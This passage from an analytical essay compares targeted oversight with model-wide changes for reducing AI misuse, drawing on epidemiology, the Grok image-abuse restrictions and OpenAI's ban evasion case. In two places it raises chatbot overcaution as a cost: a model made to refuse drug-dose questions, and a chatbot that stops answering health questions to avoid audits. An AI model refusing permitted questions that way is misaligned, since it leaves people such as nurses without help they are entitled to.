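The wider evidence is no stronger. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* (Schultz, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 18 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims against doctors. Fourteen compared results before and after a change without a control group, and only two concerned feedback from peers. Three studies reported fewer claims under programmes in which hospitals admit errors and offer compensation early, but the one original study of these programmes with a comparison group found no clear effect.

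*Data feedback and behavioural change intervention to improve primary care prescribing safety* describes a randomised trial in Scotland that shows how much a control group matters. The trial assigned 262 general practices to usual care, feedback on their risky prescriptions, or feedback with advice on changing behaviour. High-risk prescribing fell from 5.9% to 4.6% of patients at risk in the practices that received feedback alone, and from 6.0% to 5.1% in the usual-care practices, which received only educational emails. About two thirds of the improvement would therefore probably have happened without feedback. The trial covered ordinary practices as well as bad ones, so the fall in the usual-care practices was mostly a general trend and not regression to the mean. A study limited to the worst practices would have to allow for both.

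### Rose's case for changing everyone's risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in the 1980s that a large number of people at low risk can produce more disease than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 or over had by far the highest risk, but they had only 1% of all births and 13% of the affected babies. Half of the affected babies were born to mothers under 30, who had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 but accounted for 78% of births.

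Rose made a similar point about heart attacks. In a British study, the 2% of men with both risk factors and early signs of heart disease had a 22% chance of a heart attack within five years, compared with 4% for all the men. They were clearly the right people to treat first, but they had only 12% of the heart attacks, so even a perfect treatment for them would have left the other 88%.

A few AI products could each cause far more incidents than the rest and still account for a small share of the total. Suppose ten products cause 20 incidents each and another 990 cause one each. The ten account for only 200 of the 1,190 incidents, so halving their incidents would prevent 100. A change to the underlying model that cut every product's incidents by 15% would prevent about 178.

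Rose acknowledged that a measure that greatly benefits a whole population offers little to each person in it, a weakness he called the prevention paradox. People who were never going to be harmed still have to put up with its side effects. If a lab makes its model refuse more questions about drug doses, it may prevent some overdoses, but it will also frustrate nurses. Even a small side effect can outweigh the benefit when it affects hundreds of millions of users.

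Ahmadi and Lanphear (2022), in *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality*, tested Rose's idea by combining 22 studies of falling death rates from heart disease. Reducing risk factors across the population accounted for 48% of the fall (estimates ranged from 19% to 73%) and medical care for 42% (25% to 56%), so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either. Medical care is also not quite the same as targeting people at high risk.

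Rose's argument may be stronger for AI than for medicine. Persuading a whole country to eat less salt takes decades, whereas a lab can update one model and change every product that runs on it. The argument is weaker if a few actors cause most of the harm year after year. If the ten dangerous products caused 1,000 incidents each, changing the other 990 would do little to reduce the total.

### What happened when X restricted Grok

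Grok is the clearest example of a change that applied to everyone. The share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire fell from 53% in the last week of December 2025 to below 10% on 13 and 14 January 2026, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

X made at least two changes. On 9 January it limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. On 15 January it announced measures to stop Grok's account from making intimate images of people, and some of those measures were probably already working by the 13th.

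The paywall would mainly have reduced the number of images. Verified users had made 22% of the images before 9 January and made nearly all of them afterwards. If they made as many as before, the total fell by 78%. Because the share showing people in minimal attire also fell, there would have been about 96% fewer of those images. The fall could be smaller if other users paid to keep access.

The paywall can't easily explain why the share fell, unless subscribers requested very different images from other users. A filter on requests or images is a more likely cause. But there was no comparison group, and France and Britain had already opened investigations, which may have discouraged some users from requesting such images. Many images of people in minimal attire are harmless, so the figure is only a rough measure of abuse.

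Banning the worst users would have been harder. *Grok'd*, an analysis by CIR, a non-profit that investigates online harm, collected 1,625 abusive image requests from one hour on 7 January. It reports that prolific accounts made a substantial part of these requests but gives no percentage. Six of the 20 most prolific accounts had joined in 2025, so some may have been replacements for older accounts. Over half of the requests used similar or repeated wording, which a filter could recognise no matter who sent them. CIR recommends filtering common phrases and monitoring heavy users.

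The restrictions on X didn't cover Grok's separate website and app. AI Forensics found that these could still produce sexualised images on 20 January, including images far more explicit than those on X. CIR found that the website didn't require a login. Some of the abuse may have moved there, but nobody has published figures showing how much. The EU's Digital Services Act covered X but not the website or app, which gave the company a reason to fix X first. A change to the model would have affected X, the website and the app.

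### Levers for users, deployers and developers

| Level | Levers | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Account bans, identity checks | Persistent, deliberate misuse | The person returns or goes elsewhere |
| Deployer | Audits, conditions for access to a model | A badly run product | The company hides incidents or changes supplier |
| Developer | Changes to the model or its default safeguards | The same fault in many products | Costs for harmless users; no control over copies of open-weight models |

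Banning an account doesn't stop the person behind it. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after its software flagged the account and human reviewers examined it. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI explained that it hadn't told the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The shooter had evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the shooter's name (paNOW, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026).

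OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, according to the German broadcaster DW. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that the company promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to refer cases like this one in future. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. A lower threshold for referrals will send the police more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone, possibly many more, because such attacks are extremely rare.

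Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. CIR points out that a paying user has to supply billing details, although X also accepts some payments in cryptocurrency. But a teenager who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts may not do so if the chatbot asks for a passport first. It therefore makes sense to require identification for the riskiest features, such as editing photos of real people, rather than for every conversation.

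Deployers can't reappear under a new name as easily, especially if they have customers and a brand. A lab could require every deployer to keep incident records and every companion app to check users' ages. It could audit the 49 companies with the most incidents by reading a random sample of their conversations and testing their safeguards. If the pharmacy chain's chatbot kept giving dangerous advice, the lab could limit it to questions about opening hours until the chain fixed the problem. The chain could switch to another lab's model, so these conditions work best if several labs impose similar ones.

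### Wrong flags and hidden incidents

Sometimes the flagged account belongs to a victim. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks. Banning the company would punish it for the theft, while replacing the key would stop the attackers and let the company keep working.

People who lose an account need a way to challenge the decision. Anthropic lets them log in to the banned account and fill out an appeal form, and banned users on personal plans can still export their data. It reversed 1,500 of 36,000 appealed bans (4.2%) in the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). A fair procedure would also include an explanation of which rule the person broke and a deadline for deciding the appeal. This matters most for deployers, since a wrongful ban could shut down a business and cut off service to its customers.

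Oversight can also give companies a reason to record fewer incidents. Suppose a regulator audits every deployer that reports five or more incidents a year. A company with six could relabel two of them as customer-service complaints, split its product into two brands, or stop looking for incidents before the year ends. Its record would improve without any change to its product. Legal reporting duties don't solve this if they apply only to incidents that a company knows about.

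Scrutiny can change how people work as well as what they record. The Los Angeles Police Department made officers more accountable for public complaints in 1998 and relaxed the rules in late 2002. The economist Canice Prendergast found that officers responded to the stricter rules by disengaging from policing. He suggests that one cause was that suspects had more influence over the oversight of officers than victims of crime did. Similarly, an AI company that faces an audit after every harmful conversation about health might stop its chatbot from answering health questions, including those it answers well.

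A regulator can reduce these incentives by auditing some deployers at random, including ones with clean records. Random audits also show how many incidents the threshold misses. The penalty for hiding an incident must be large enough that concealment loses money on average. If hiding an incident saves a company $50,000 by avoiding an audit, and the company has a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $1 million. Reporting a near miss should carry no penalty.

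### Choosing a lever

To compare targeted oversight with a change for everybody, an analyst can estimate how much of next year's total harm the oversight would prevent:

share prevented = share of next year's harm from flagged actors × share of it that oversight stops × share that doesn't move elsewhere

In the example with 1,000 deployers, the 49 flagged ones would cause about 24% of next year's incidents. If audits stopped half of those incidents and a fifth of the prevented harm reappeared at other companies, the audits would prevent 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.8, or roughly 10%, of all incidents. A design change that made every product 15% safer would prevent more, if none of the harm it prevented moved elsewhere. If the flagged deployers caused 60% of next year's incidents, the audits would prevent 24% under the same assumptions and be the better choice. The choice also depends on what each option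 costs, and a regulator can often do both.

Chalfin and Kaplan distinguish between harm that is concentrated and harm that is predictable, since removing the worst actors works well only when it is both. Adding the level at which the harm arises gives a rule for choosing a lever:

| Pattern in the data | First choice |
|---|---|
| The same few users cause much of the harm each year | Ban them after human review, and check identity for risky features |
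| The same few deployers have high rates after adjusting for use and case mix | Audit them and set conditions for access |
| A few actors cause much of the harm, but different ones each year | Build safeguards that apply to everyone, and respond quickly to new cases |
| Many products on one model have the same fault | Change the model |
| Many low-risk actors cause most of the harm | Change the model or its default safeguards |
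| A few large products cause most of the harm at average rates | Improve those products first, without treating their owners as offenders |
| There are too few incidents to tell | Audit at random and improve detection before ranking anyone |

When the data fit more than one row, a regulator should start with measures it can easily reverse, such as a temporary limit on a risky feature. It can apply them to a random half of the eligible deployers and compare the results before closing accounts or cutting off a company.
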